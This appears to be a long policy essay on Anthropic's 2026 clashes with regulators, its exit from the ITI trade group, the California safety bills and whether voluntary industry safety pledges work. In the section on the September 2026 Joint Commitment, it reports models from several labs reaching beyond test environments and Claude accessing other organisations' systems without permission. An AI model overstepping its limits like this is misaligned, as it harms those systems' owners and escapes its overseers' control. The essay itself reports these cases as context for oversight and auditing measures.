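LeCun's jibe at Amodei assumes that Anthropic told everyone its models were dangerous and that officials believed it. There is some truth to this. Anthropic briefed senior officials on an earlier Mythos model in April, before anyone outside the company could use it. In June, days after confidentially filing for its share sale, it also suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long called such statements "doom marketing".

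But a simpler explanation also fits these events, which is that officials were worried because the models were very capable. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, Lawfare reported, although OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms and used words about risk far less often than Anthropic did. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, so it may have been treated more harshly because of its warnings or its earlier fight with the administration. Still, OpenAI's experience suggests that a more agreeable lab would not have escaped scrutiny entirely.

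The Commerce Department's internal records on the June order might show whether officials relied on Anthropic's public warnings, their own tests of the models, or both. In the Pentagon case, officials complained in their own memo about Anthropic's behaviour "through the press", which gave Lin direct evidence of motive.

A warning can be correct even when it hurts the lab that gives it. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 really were dangerous in the wrong hands, a lab that avoided the order by keeping quiet would have hidden something officials needed to know.

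### Valuation and revenue

Investors do not seem to have been frightened off. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, according to the newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. In May, after the ban and the designation, it raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC* rounded to just under $1 trillion. Excluding the new money, investors valued the company at more than twice what they had three months earlier.

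Anthropic's May valuation shows that fighting the government did not make the company unattractive to investors, but it doesn't prove that the dispute cost nothing. If the dispute had lowered the valuation by 5%, Anthropic would otherwise have been worth about $1,016 billion, and the $51 billion loss would have been hidden by the much larger overall gain.

Anthropic's revenue also kept growing, though more slowly. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. He considered this poor by Anthropic's standards, though it would be spectacular for almost any other company, and thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI. The quarter ran from July to September, so it included the open-weights letter and the criticism that followed.

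Mowshowitz had several other explanations, none of which depends on anyone caring about a missing signature. Users disliked some of Anthropic's recent Opus models, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Fable had problems with data retention, which can put off businesses that handle confidential information. Some people claimed that AI use dips in the summer. The cheaper Kimi K3 may also have taken some customers.

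The June order complicates the comparison further. The growth figure implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion. If the shutdown had cost Anthropic $400 million in June, second-quarter revenue would otherwise have been $12 billion, and third-quarter growth would have been 40% instead of 45%. But customers who switched to a competitor in June and stayed there would have reduced third-quarter revenue. It's impossible to tell from the published totals which effect was larger.

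### Isolating the cost of not signing

Most of the known harm came from the government, in disputes over contract terms and access to models. The open-weights letter can't have caused it, because the ban and the export order both came first. The ban came in February, five months before the letter, while Anthropic was refusing a customer's terms. The export order came in June, six weeks before the letter, when Anthropic wasn't refusing anything. No major customer is known to have left because Anthropic didn't sign the letter in July.

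Regularly disagreeing with its industry could still hurt a lab indirectly by leaving it with fewer allies in Washington when officials consider punishing it, and refusing one more letter could add to that isolation. This is plausible, but the trade associations' support in April is evidence against it, since they helped Anthropic despite its long record of unpopular positions.

Customer records would provide a much better test than company-wide revenue. Suppose monthly growth in spending on Claude fell from 10% to 6% after the letter among customers that signed it, and from 10% to 8% among those that did not. The signers' growth would have fallen by two percentage points more. But companies that signed probably like open models more than most, so the difference may come from moving some work to Kimi K3 rather than from penalizing Anthropic.

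Their spending on OpenAI's closed models would help separate the two explanations, because OpenAI signed the letter. If the signers' spending on those models slowed by the same extra two points, cheap open models would be the likelier cause. If only their spending on Claude slowed, Anthropic's refusal would become a more plausible cause, although the customers might also have preferred Astra. Cloud companies that sell both labs' models could make this comparison, but they have little reason to publish it.

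Market prices might also provide a measure. Barnett and King used share prices to measure the effect of chemical accidents, but Anthropic had no listed shares in July. Prediction markets on its value existed by October, when Mowshowitz estimated that they fell about 4% on the third-quarter figures. If they were already active in July, hourly prices might show a reaction to the letter on the 24th, to OpenAI's and Google's signatures over the following days, or to Amodei's reply late on the 27th. But Moonshot had planned to release Kimi K3's weights on the 27th, which could also have moved prices that day.

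## How trade associations and standards bodies set a common position, and what happens when members leave

A company can refuse to sign an open letter, but a trade association speaks for all its members, including any that disagree. Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington association for technology companies, in September 2026. Oil, car and power companies quit associations over climate policy years earlier, and enough time has passed to see the results.

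### How many members end up with one position

Trade associations get most of their income from dues, which usually rise with a member's revenue. Besides lobbying, members get early news of bills, meetings with officials and seats on committees. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that private benefits like these hold large groups together, since a company can benefit from successful lobbying without having paid for it. A company may therefore join for the private benefits even if it dislikes much of the lobbying.

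A trade association's staff typically draft a position as a letter or testimony and send it to a policy committee of the members' own lobbyists and lawyers. Committee members comment by a deadline, and staff revise the text. The board may step in if a dispute is serious. Many members never reply, either because the bill doesn't affect them or because they hope other members won't object on their own issues later. Staff tend to treat silence as consent.

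A few members can decide an association's position when most of the others have little at stake. Suppose a bill would badly hurt three of an association's 80 members, one member wants it to pass, and the other 76 hardly care. If staff propose a letter opposing the bill and the 76 stay quiet, staff can truthfully report that 79 of 80 members accept it. If staff propose endorsing the bill instead, the three object, and the proposal is dropped because nobody wants a fight with them.

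Associations lean towards the members who care most about an issue. On regulation, these are usually the companies that would have to pay for it, so the common position is often close to what the most resistant members will accept. Money can add to their influence. The New York Times reported in 2010 that 45 donors had supplied nearly half of the $140 million in contributions that the US Chamber of Commerce received in 2008.

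A safety-focused lab can benefit from the same process when it wants something that no other member opposes. Flynn (2026) testified for ITI before the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June (*Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). He asked Congress to act against foreign companies that distil American models and to give more money to the government office that assesses frontier models. Amodei wanted action on distillation and more testing too, so Anthropic's dues also paid for lobbying it agreed with.

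### Anthropic's exit from ITI

Anthropic left over three bills meant to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools away from China:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would make the Commerce Department notify Congress, and wait through a review period, before it licensed sales of sensitive chips to adversary nations.
- The Chip Security Act would make companies track the location of exported AI chips, to expose smuggling.
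- The MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict their own sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

All three had strong support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved them 42–2, 42–0 and 36–8 respectively, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that backed them. In July 2026, sponsors expected to attach them to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to an article reposted in *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a measure attached to it has a far better chance of becoming law than a standalone bill.

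ITI had opposed chip tracking since at least the previous autumn. In a letter to congressional leaders, ITI (2025) warned that Chinese chipmakers would advertise their own products as "tracking-free", and proposed a study of the technology instead. Flynn added in June that a tracking mandate would increase fears abroad that Washington controlled American technology. He also objected to Congress setting technical limits in law for years, because the Commerce Department could not adjust them as chips improved. This is a fair worry about any statute on a fast-moving technology, but supporters wanted the limits in law because an administration can relax its own rules at any time.

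Flynn objected to the Chip Security Act, which Anthropic supported. He told senators that he represented 80 companies, including "leading frontier AI labs", and a footnote cited Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example of ITI members' cybersecurity work. A senator who knew only this testimony would have assumed that Anthropic opposed the bill too. ITI's letter of September 2025, which Anthropic may have been too late to join, carried a disclaimer that it was "not the position of any one company". That gives a dissenting member some protection, but the disclaimer was in a footnote, while the claim to speak for 80 companies was in the opening sentence.

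ITI wrote to the Senate and House Armed Services Committees asking them to strip all three bills from the defence package. The following week, Axios' *Scoop* reported that Anthropic was ending its membership because of that campaign. ITI's spokesperson confirmed the reason and described opposition to the bills as "the broad consensus position of the ITI membership". If ITI had required unanimity, Anthropic could have stopped it from taking a position by objecting, but a broad consensus let the other members go ahead without Anthropic.

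The spokesperson also said that "our membership is aligned" against the bills, a claim that was easier to make once the known dissenter was leaving. Google, OpenAI and Nvidia all remained members. Nvidia had an obvious interest in selling more chips, but it is hard to know whether Google and OpenAI agreed with ITI or didn't think the issue was worth disputing. Anthropic also had an interest, since the bills would make it harder for Chinese competitors to train models.

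Anthropic gave up an ally when it left ITI, and it did so while its court case was still undecided. On 4 March, ITI had written to Pete Hegseth that it was "concerned" about a supply-chain designation over a procurement dispute. Reuters' *Exclusive-Big Tech group tells Pentagon's Hegseth they are 'concerned' about declaring Anthropic* (2026) noted that the letter didn't mention Anthropic by name, though the reference was obvious. ITI was also one of the four associations that filed a brief in the case, as TechNet announced.

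Anthropic kept some industry support. When the appeals court ruled against it on 25 September, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) objected the same day in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026). CCIA's members still had reason to fear similar treatment, whether or not Anthropic belonged to ITI.

The three bills have since advanced, though Semafor reported in August that they faced White House opposition. On 3 December Tim Scott, who had chaired the hearing where Flynn testified, signalled his support for a slate of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval congressional leaders needed to include all three in the final defence package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).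 Congress had yet to pass the package.

Anthropic's departure from ITI probably had little to do with this. The lopsided committee votes came months earlier, and three conservative groups were pressing House leaders to keep the bills. At most, the departure stopped ITI from implying that every frontier lab among its members opposed the bills.

### Two California bills

Anthropic had already taken a different position from technology associations in California, but it is not known to have resigned from any. It was much more hesitant about SB 1047, the first of two state safety bills, than about its successor, SB 53.

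SB 1047, which legislators debated in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The associations opposed it, as did OpenAI. Anthropic at first offered to support the bill only if legislators amended it. After they made many of the changes it wanted, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic wasn't certain of this. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, called for the bill to pass. Newsom vetoed it.

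SB 53 followed in 2025 and relied mostly on disclosure. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but the state would not prescribe how safe a model had to be. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on 8 September and criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. It argued that without a law, labs could be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Since Anthropic already published most of what SB 53 required, the law would require little change from it and would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by disclosing less.

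The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposed to the bill, and TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce as opposed unless legislators amended it further. It names Anthropic as the only frontier developer in support, but warns that some groups might not have updated their positions after the latest changes.

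The committee explained that legislators had made these large changes to address opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. They raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Risk assessments of models used only inside a company would go confidentially to a state agency instead of to the public. Legislators also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the bill covered, and replaced it with a state department that could only recommend changes.

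The penalties in California's AI bills fell sharply within a year. Under SB 1047, a developer whose model caused deaths or other serious harm could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that took $200 million of computing, the maximum would be $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for a repeat. SB 53's fines are mainly for breaking disclosure rules rather than causing harm, but a $1 million fine is trivial for any company with more than $500 million in revenue.

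Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days after the last of these amendments. It asked for more detailed disclosure of tests and for regulators to be able to update the rules, so it would apparently have accepted a somewhat stronger bill. The associations failed to prevent the law, which Newsom signed on 29 September, but they had considerable influence on its contents. By the time a lab supports regulation that its industry opposes, the opponents may already have negotiated most of the terms.

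### Companies that left over climate policy

The Global Climate Coalition, founded in 1989, was the main American business group fighting limits on greenhouse gases. BP left in 1997, the year its chief executive, John Browne, said that companies should act on climate change without waiting for conclusive proof. Shell announced its departure in April 1998 because the coalition was campaigning against the Kyoto Protocol, the new treaty on emissions. Ford left in December 1999 after concluding that membership was hindering its environmental plans.

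BP suffered socially at first. Someone at the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main association, reportedly complained that the company had "left the church". Yet there is little sign that leaving hurt its business. Its competitor Amoco agreed to merge with it in 1998, and governments kept granting it access to oil. Leaving doesn't seem to have hurt Shell or Ford much either.

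The coalition fared worse. DaimlerChrysler, Texaco and General Motors left within a few months of Ford, and in 2000 the coalition stopped taking individual companies as members and became a group of trade associations. The departures destroyed the coalition, which shut down in 2002, but by then President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, as the coalition had wanted. BP and Shell also stayed in API, which belonged to the coalition, so for years they helped to fund an association whose position they had publicly rejected.

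Their later conduct only partly matched their words. BP promised to cut emissions from its own operations to 10% below 1990 levels by 2010, and announced in 2002 that it had already done so. Shell reported meeting a similar target that year. Neither target covered emissions from the fuel that customers burned, which account for most of an oil company's emissions, and both companies kept investing mainly in oil and gas. Ford promised in 2000 to improve the fuel economy of its sport utility vehicles by 25% within five years, but backed away from that promise in 2003. A year later, an association of carmakers that included Ford sued to stop California from limiting greenhouse gases from cars.

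The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, lost several members in the autumn of 2009. It was fighting a climate bill in Congress, and one of its officials had called for a public trial of climate science, comparing it to the 1925 Scopes trial over teaching evolution. In September, three power companies, PG&E, PNM Resources and Exelon, announced that they were leaving. Apple followed in October. Nike gave up its board seat but remained a member, saying it could do more for climate legislation from inside.

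Leaving did not visibly harm any of the companies, and the Chamber barely changed its position. Its president, Tom Donohue, wrote to Apple that it had misunderstood that position. The publicity led reporters to examine the Chamber's claim that it represented three million businesses, and the Chamber soon acknowledged that only about 300,000 were direct members. But the climate bill failed in the Senate in 2010, and the Chamber did not endorse a market-based climate policy until 2021.

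The power companies' principles matched their financial interests. Exelon ran the largest fleet of nuclear plants in the country, which would earn more if coal and gas plants had to pay for their emissions. PNM is a harder case because it owned coal plants, and it kept burning coal at its San Juan plant until 2022. Apple's record fits its stated position better. By 2018 it reported that renewable electricity powered all its own offices, shops and data centres, though most emissions from making its products came from suppliers.

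In January 2021 the French oil company Total left the American Petroleum Institute (API). It cited API's support for weaker rules on methane, its opposition to subsidies for electric cars and its donations to politicians who opposed the Paris climate agreement. ExxonMobil, Chevron, BP and Shell stayed. API endorsed a carbon price two months later, but Joe Biden had just become president and Democrats controlled Congress, so Total's exit was at most a small part of the reason.

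Total lost its say in API's decisions, but outsiders could see few other losses. It largely acted in line with its position on methane and reported that it had more than halved its methane emissions between 2020 and 2024. It also went ahead with a major oil project in Uganda. In 2025 a Paris court found that some of its advertising about becoming carbon neutral had misled consumers.

These companies chose when to leave, presumably when they expected the harm to be small, so their experience doesn't show that every company could leave with little damage. Most of them also sold to customers who had no stake in the dispute. Anthropic depends more on its fellow members. Google, which stayed in ITI, supplies it with computing power and also competes with it.

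### What consensus means in a standards body

Members of a standards committee argue over technical text, and dissenters usually have more formal rights there than on a trade association's policy committee. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines consensus as general agreement in which no important group with a stake in the matter sustains its opposition on a substantial issue. The committee must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. ISO notes that "consensus need not imply unanimity".

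The outcome depends largely on what the committee's leadership counts as an "important part" and a "substantial issue". One company's dislike of a definition is unlikely to qualify, but an objection from several countries that a safety test is unsound probably would. ISO's rules give sustained opponents a right to a hearing but explicitly deny them a veto.

A draft international standard passes its ballot if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count. If 24 countries vote, the draft can pass with six votes against but not seven. Companies have no vote, since each country votes through its national standards body. A lab that objects must first persuade the other companies, academics and officials in its own national committee, and then hope that other countries agree.

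Before the ballot, a dissenter can still submit comments that the committee has to address, propose other wording, and appeal if the committee ignores the rules. It may have more leverage if it owns a patent that the standard would require people to use. Under ISO's patent policy, if the owner refuses to license the patent, the committee must leave out the parts of the standard that depend on it. Without such a patent, a lone company can delay a standard or refuse to adopt it, but it cannot stop everyone else from using it.

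The European Union's AI standards show how time pressure can weaken those rights. JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A company that rejects the standard may prove compliance another way, but it has to convince regulators on its own.

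The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts and to publish a standard after a successful first ballot, skipping the usual second vote. The changes save months, but they also give a dissenter fewer people to persuade during drafting and one less chance to block the result. Industry was already well represented on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies.

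### The EFF's resignation from the World Wide Web Consortium

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes the technical standards for web pages. In 2013 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights non-profit, joined it and promptly objected to Encrypted Media Extensions, a proposal to let browsers work with the copy-protection software that services such as Netflix use. The EFF feared that companies would use laws against breaking copy protection to sue security researchers who found flaws in browsers, or people who adapted videos for disabled viewers.

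The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) disliked copy protection but offered to let the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publish the standard if members promised not to sue people who bypassed the protection for otherwise lawful work. Supporters of the standard would not agree, and in July 2017 the W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, decided to go ahead without the promise. The EFF appealed to the full membership, the first such appeal in the W3C's history. Members upheld the decision by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions. The W3C published the standard on 18 September, and the EFF resigned the same day.

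The W3C defined consensus more strictly than ISO, because a single formal objection was enough to prevent it, but the W3C's director could approve a standard without consensus. About 35% of the members who took a side in the vote opposed the decision. That share would have defeated a draft in an ISO ballot, where more than a quarter of votes against is enough to block it. A dissenter therefore needs to know who can overrule an objection as well as how the organisation defines consensus.

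The EFF's resignation did not change the standard, which the main browsers already supported. The EFF lost its vote in later W3C decisions but had no customers to lose, and it kept to its position by continuing to challenge the American copy-protection law in court. During its four years as a member, it had at least forced the W3C to hold a vote, which showed how many members shared its doubts. If it had left in 2013, the public might have taken the standard for a routine technical matter.

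### Leaving or arguing from inside

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and trying to change it while remaining a member "voice". He argued that the members who care most about an organisation's failings are often the first to leave, which removes the people most likely to fix them. If Anthropic was the ITI member most in favour of chip controls, its departure will make ITI's next discussion of them easier for members who oppose them.

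A member's objections carry more weight when the member might leave. An association that expects to lose a large member has a reason to soften a letter or stay out of the dispute. Once the member has left, it can no longer use that threat. Neither Anthropic nor ITI has said publicly whether Anthropic warned that it would leave if ITI sent its letter, so it is unclear whether ITI decided the letter was worth losing Anthropic or never faced that choice.

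A member's threat to leave is more effective in a smaller organisation. Anthropic was one of about 80 companies in ITI, so the association could easily carry on without it. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, and if Anthropic left, the Forum could hardly go on describing its conclusions as an industry consensus. Anthropic's objections should therefore have more influence there, even if it never mentions leaving.

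A company can also stay and disagree openly. Shell tried this in 2019, when it published a review comparing its climate positions with those of 19 associations. It left one, a refiners' group, and stayed in nine others, including API and the US Chamber of Commerce, despite finding some differences with them. When a company publishes such differences, officials can see that the association doesn't speak for it on those points. But the company's dues still pay for the lobbying, and it can use the review to look independent while benefiting from the association's work.

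Staying makes the most sense for a lab while a position is still open to change, or when other members may privately agree with the lab. The case for leaving is stronger once the association has campaigned publicly for a position and is using the lab's membership to add weight to it. Anthropic had reached that point with ITI, at least on chips. But Hirschman noted that leaving an organisation does not always free people from its effects. If ITI had persuaded Congress to drop the three bills, Anthropic would have faced the same competition from China as every company that stayed.

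## Whether voluntary commitments lift or lower the most careful signer

A lab that is already more careful than its peers can often sign an industry-wide pledge without doing anything new. The pledge may then make its extra care easier to afford, because rivals have to spend more too, or it may give rivals the same credit for doing less. In older industries where researchers have studied such pledges, the outcome depended heavily on whether anyone checked that signers complied.

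### What a shared minimum does to the leader's incentives

Suppose a careful lab spends $100 million a year on safety testing, its rivals spend $20 million each, and all of them sign a pledge that costs $50 million a year to meet. If the rivals comply, the careful lab's cost disadvantage falls from $80 million to $50 million.

If nobody checks, the rivals can keep spending $20 million and still advertise that they meet the same pledge. The careful lab still spends $80 million more than they do, but some customers and officials will no longer see what the extra money buys. The lab could halve its spending and still keep its word, which would have been harder when people knew only about its own higher standard.

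The pledge doesn't require this cut, and a lab whose staff care about safety may resist it for years. Whether the most careful signers actually lower their standards is an empirical question, but most studies test instead whether members as a group did better than non-members.

### Responsible Care without inspectors

The best-known study, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), covers Responsible Care, the chemical industry programme that seems to have protected the industry's reputation after Bhopal. In the 1990s the main American trade association required every member to adopt the programme's codes, but no outside inspector checked whether they had, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

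King and Lenox compared each plant's toxic emissions with what its size and line of business would predict. They used the emissions data that plants must report to the US government, covering roughly 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

Members chose to join, so they may have differed from other firms in unmeasured ways. But later work that tried to correct for this also produced unfavourable results for the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants owned by non-members.

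In a companion study, the same two economists found the opposite for accidents, estimating that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of one at members' plants by about 69%. The reason may be that an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, a pledge without enforcement can help companies do what already benefits them, perhaps by spreading good practice, but does much less to reduce harm to outsiders.

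None of this shows that the cleanest chemical companies got worse, because an average can hide a careful member that kept its standards while others used the programme as cover. The association eventually decided that trust was not enough, and in the 2000s it began requiring outside auditors to certify members' management systems.

### Early and late joiners of the Climate Challenge

Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, addressed what happens to leaders more directly, because they separated companies by when they joined. They studied the Climate Challenge, a US Department of Energy programme with electric utilities that ran from 1995 to 2000. Each utility chose its own steps to limit greenhouse gases, and the government did not penalise those that failed.

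As a group, participants did not reduce emissions significantly more than other utilities. Early joiners did make real reductions, but late joiners mostly took part symbolically. The early joiners were also under more political pressure in their home states and had closer ties to the industry's trade association. They needed the programme to look credible, and once it did, later companies could share the credit without much effort.

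The early joiners therefore don't seem to have become as weak as the late ones, at least within five years. Whether the programme improved their performance is less clear, since utilities under heavy pressure from their states might have cut emissions anyway. Delmas and Montes-Sancho's result suggests that a weak pledge fails mainly because it does not improve the laggards' performance. That still hurts a leader that joined hoping its competitors would be held to the same standard.

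### Mutual inspection in the nuclear industry

American nuclear utilities did much better. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the political scientist Joseph Rees studied in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could close all their plants.

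INPO inspected every plant with teams that included experienced staff on loan from other utilities. Each team spent weeks watching operators, compared the plant with the industry's best practice rather than the legal minimum, and gave it a grade. INPO kept the grades secret from the public, but at a private annual meeting it told the chief executives how their plants ranked. A poor grade was humiliating and could raise a utility's insurance premiums.

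Emergency reactor shutdowns, a common sign of operating trouble, fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. INPO can't be credited with the whole decline, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Rees relied mainly on interviews and documents, and had no comparison group of plants that INPO did not inspect.

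Peer pressure had limits even there. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the board of the plant's owner, and the company's top two executives left the following year. Rees concluded that INPO's persuasion worked partly because everyone knew the NRC backed it.

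A leading utility had good reason to stay ahead under this system, because its methods became the benchmark for others and its inspectors could see whether the others were catching up. But most utilities were regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing each other how they worked. Frontier labs compete for the same customers and staff, so they would be far less willing to let a rival's engineers watch them for two weeks.

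### What separated the successes from the failures

INPO had inspections, ways to punish poor performers, and a regulator that could step in. In the 1990s, Responsible Care had neither inspections nor ways to punish poor performers. The Climate Challenge also lacked both, and the threat of federal climate rules faded during the programme.

Without inspection, nobody can tell a careful signer from a careless one. Sanctions penalize the careless one. A credible threat of regulation gives the group a reason to sanction its own members, which companies otherwise dislike doing.

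Threats can also backfire. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised to police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment, and plants with poor records seldom followed through. Steady outside scrutiny thus seems more useful than a promise made under threat.

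### How AI companies scored on their pledges

The White House commitments of 2023 had no inspectors, so outsiders have had to judge compliance from public documents. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight promises. Fifteen of the companies had signed in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%.

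The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. Companies usually want to protect their weights anyway, since theft harms the lab that loses them. The low scores probably arose because Wang and colleagues could count only what companies disclosed, and companies avoid describing their defences in public. A zero may mean poor security or just a lack of disclosure, which is a good argument for letting an auditor inspect the defences.

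The companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher on average than those that signed in September, much as early joiners of the Climate Challenge outperformed late ones. The September group included companies such as Nvidia and Scale AI, for which some promises about frontier models made less sense, so part of the gap may reflect differences in what the companies sell.

The Seoul commitments of 2024, in which companies promised to publish safety frameworks, produced more documents than earlier pledges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. In late 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not stated in numbers how much risk they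 would accept, or said at what point they would pause development.

SaferAI's criteria are much stricter than the Seoul text, so the top score of 35% doesn't mean that the best company broke its commitments. A company could reach 52% by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion, so even the highest scorer had a lot to learn from its peers. Making every company publish a framework could therefore improve the leader as well as the laggards, provided that the leader learns from the others' strengths and doesn't treat their gaps as permission to do less.

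No official body enforces the Seoul commitments or settles disputes over them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing a model before publishing full safety information. The company replied that it was meeting them.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities goes further than either of these on inspection. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed it with President Trump at the White House roundtable on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 pledge, did not sign it.

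The roundtable followed a run of accidents. Amodei and Sam Altman had also called for slower development, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed models that reached beyond their test environments, and that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude accessing other organisations' systems without permission.

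The text sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
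3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The pledge rests on the premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. That is a reasonable statement of duty, but as a plan for governing an industry it omits the case in which one company's carelessness harms everyone else. Fear of that case kept INPO's members working together.

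The agreement has no penalties, so a signer that skipped the audit would risk little more than embarrassment. It originally had no deadlines either, but the administration published some after the companies met the White House's AI task force in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee.

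The dates make the pledge easier to check, since a reporter can ask in January who each company's auditor is. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies have not promised to publish the results. Each company also chooses and presumably pays its own auditor. Financial auditing works that way too, but there the law sets out what auditors must examine, and a regulator can punish them for missing fraud.

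AI auditors have less to guide them than INPO's inspectors, who knew what a well-run reactor looked like. When OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June, Khan (2026) objected in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there were no agreed methods yet for measuring loss of control, and that a corps of certified assessors would have to be built from scratch. She also noted that the proposed annual audit would test whether a lab complies with its own framework, but not whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified. These objections apply at least as strongly to auditors that companies must hire within weeks.

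### How far it falls short of Anthropic's June proposal

On 10 June 2026, less than four months before the signing, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. He explained that Anthropic had earlier supported laws requiring only disclosure because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and premature rules might have wasted effort on the wrong ones. He thought the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview meant this reason no longer applied.

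Anthropic's proposal would require a qualified third party to test models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of those four areas, and with protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to secure their weights and report serious incidents promptly.

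OpenAI's blueprint, published eight days earlier, would make evaluation mandatory too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, would conduct it. As Khan pointed out, CAISI could not stop a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

| | Joint Commitment, September | OpenAI's blueprint, June | Anthropic's proposal, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Federal law | Federal law |
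| Outside examiner | Auditor hired by the company | CAISI, plus annual private audits | Government agency, or private testers it authorises |
| Test before release | Not required | Required, with a time limit | Required |
| Power to block a release | None | None | Government |

The table shows that OpenAI and Anthropic both signed a pledge much weaker than what they had asked Congress for in June. Anthropic gave up more on paper because it had asked for more, but OpenAI's stated position was also well above the pledge, so it is hard to argue that the pledge simply pulled Anthropic down to OpenAI's level.

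The Joint Commitment applies controls during training, when a model may already be dangerous inside the company, and gives board members a specific job. The FAA comparison leaves out both measures, which a lab could usefully adopt under any law.

### Did signing dilute Anthropic's position?

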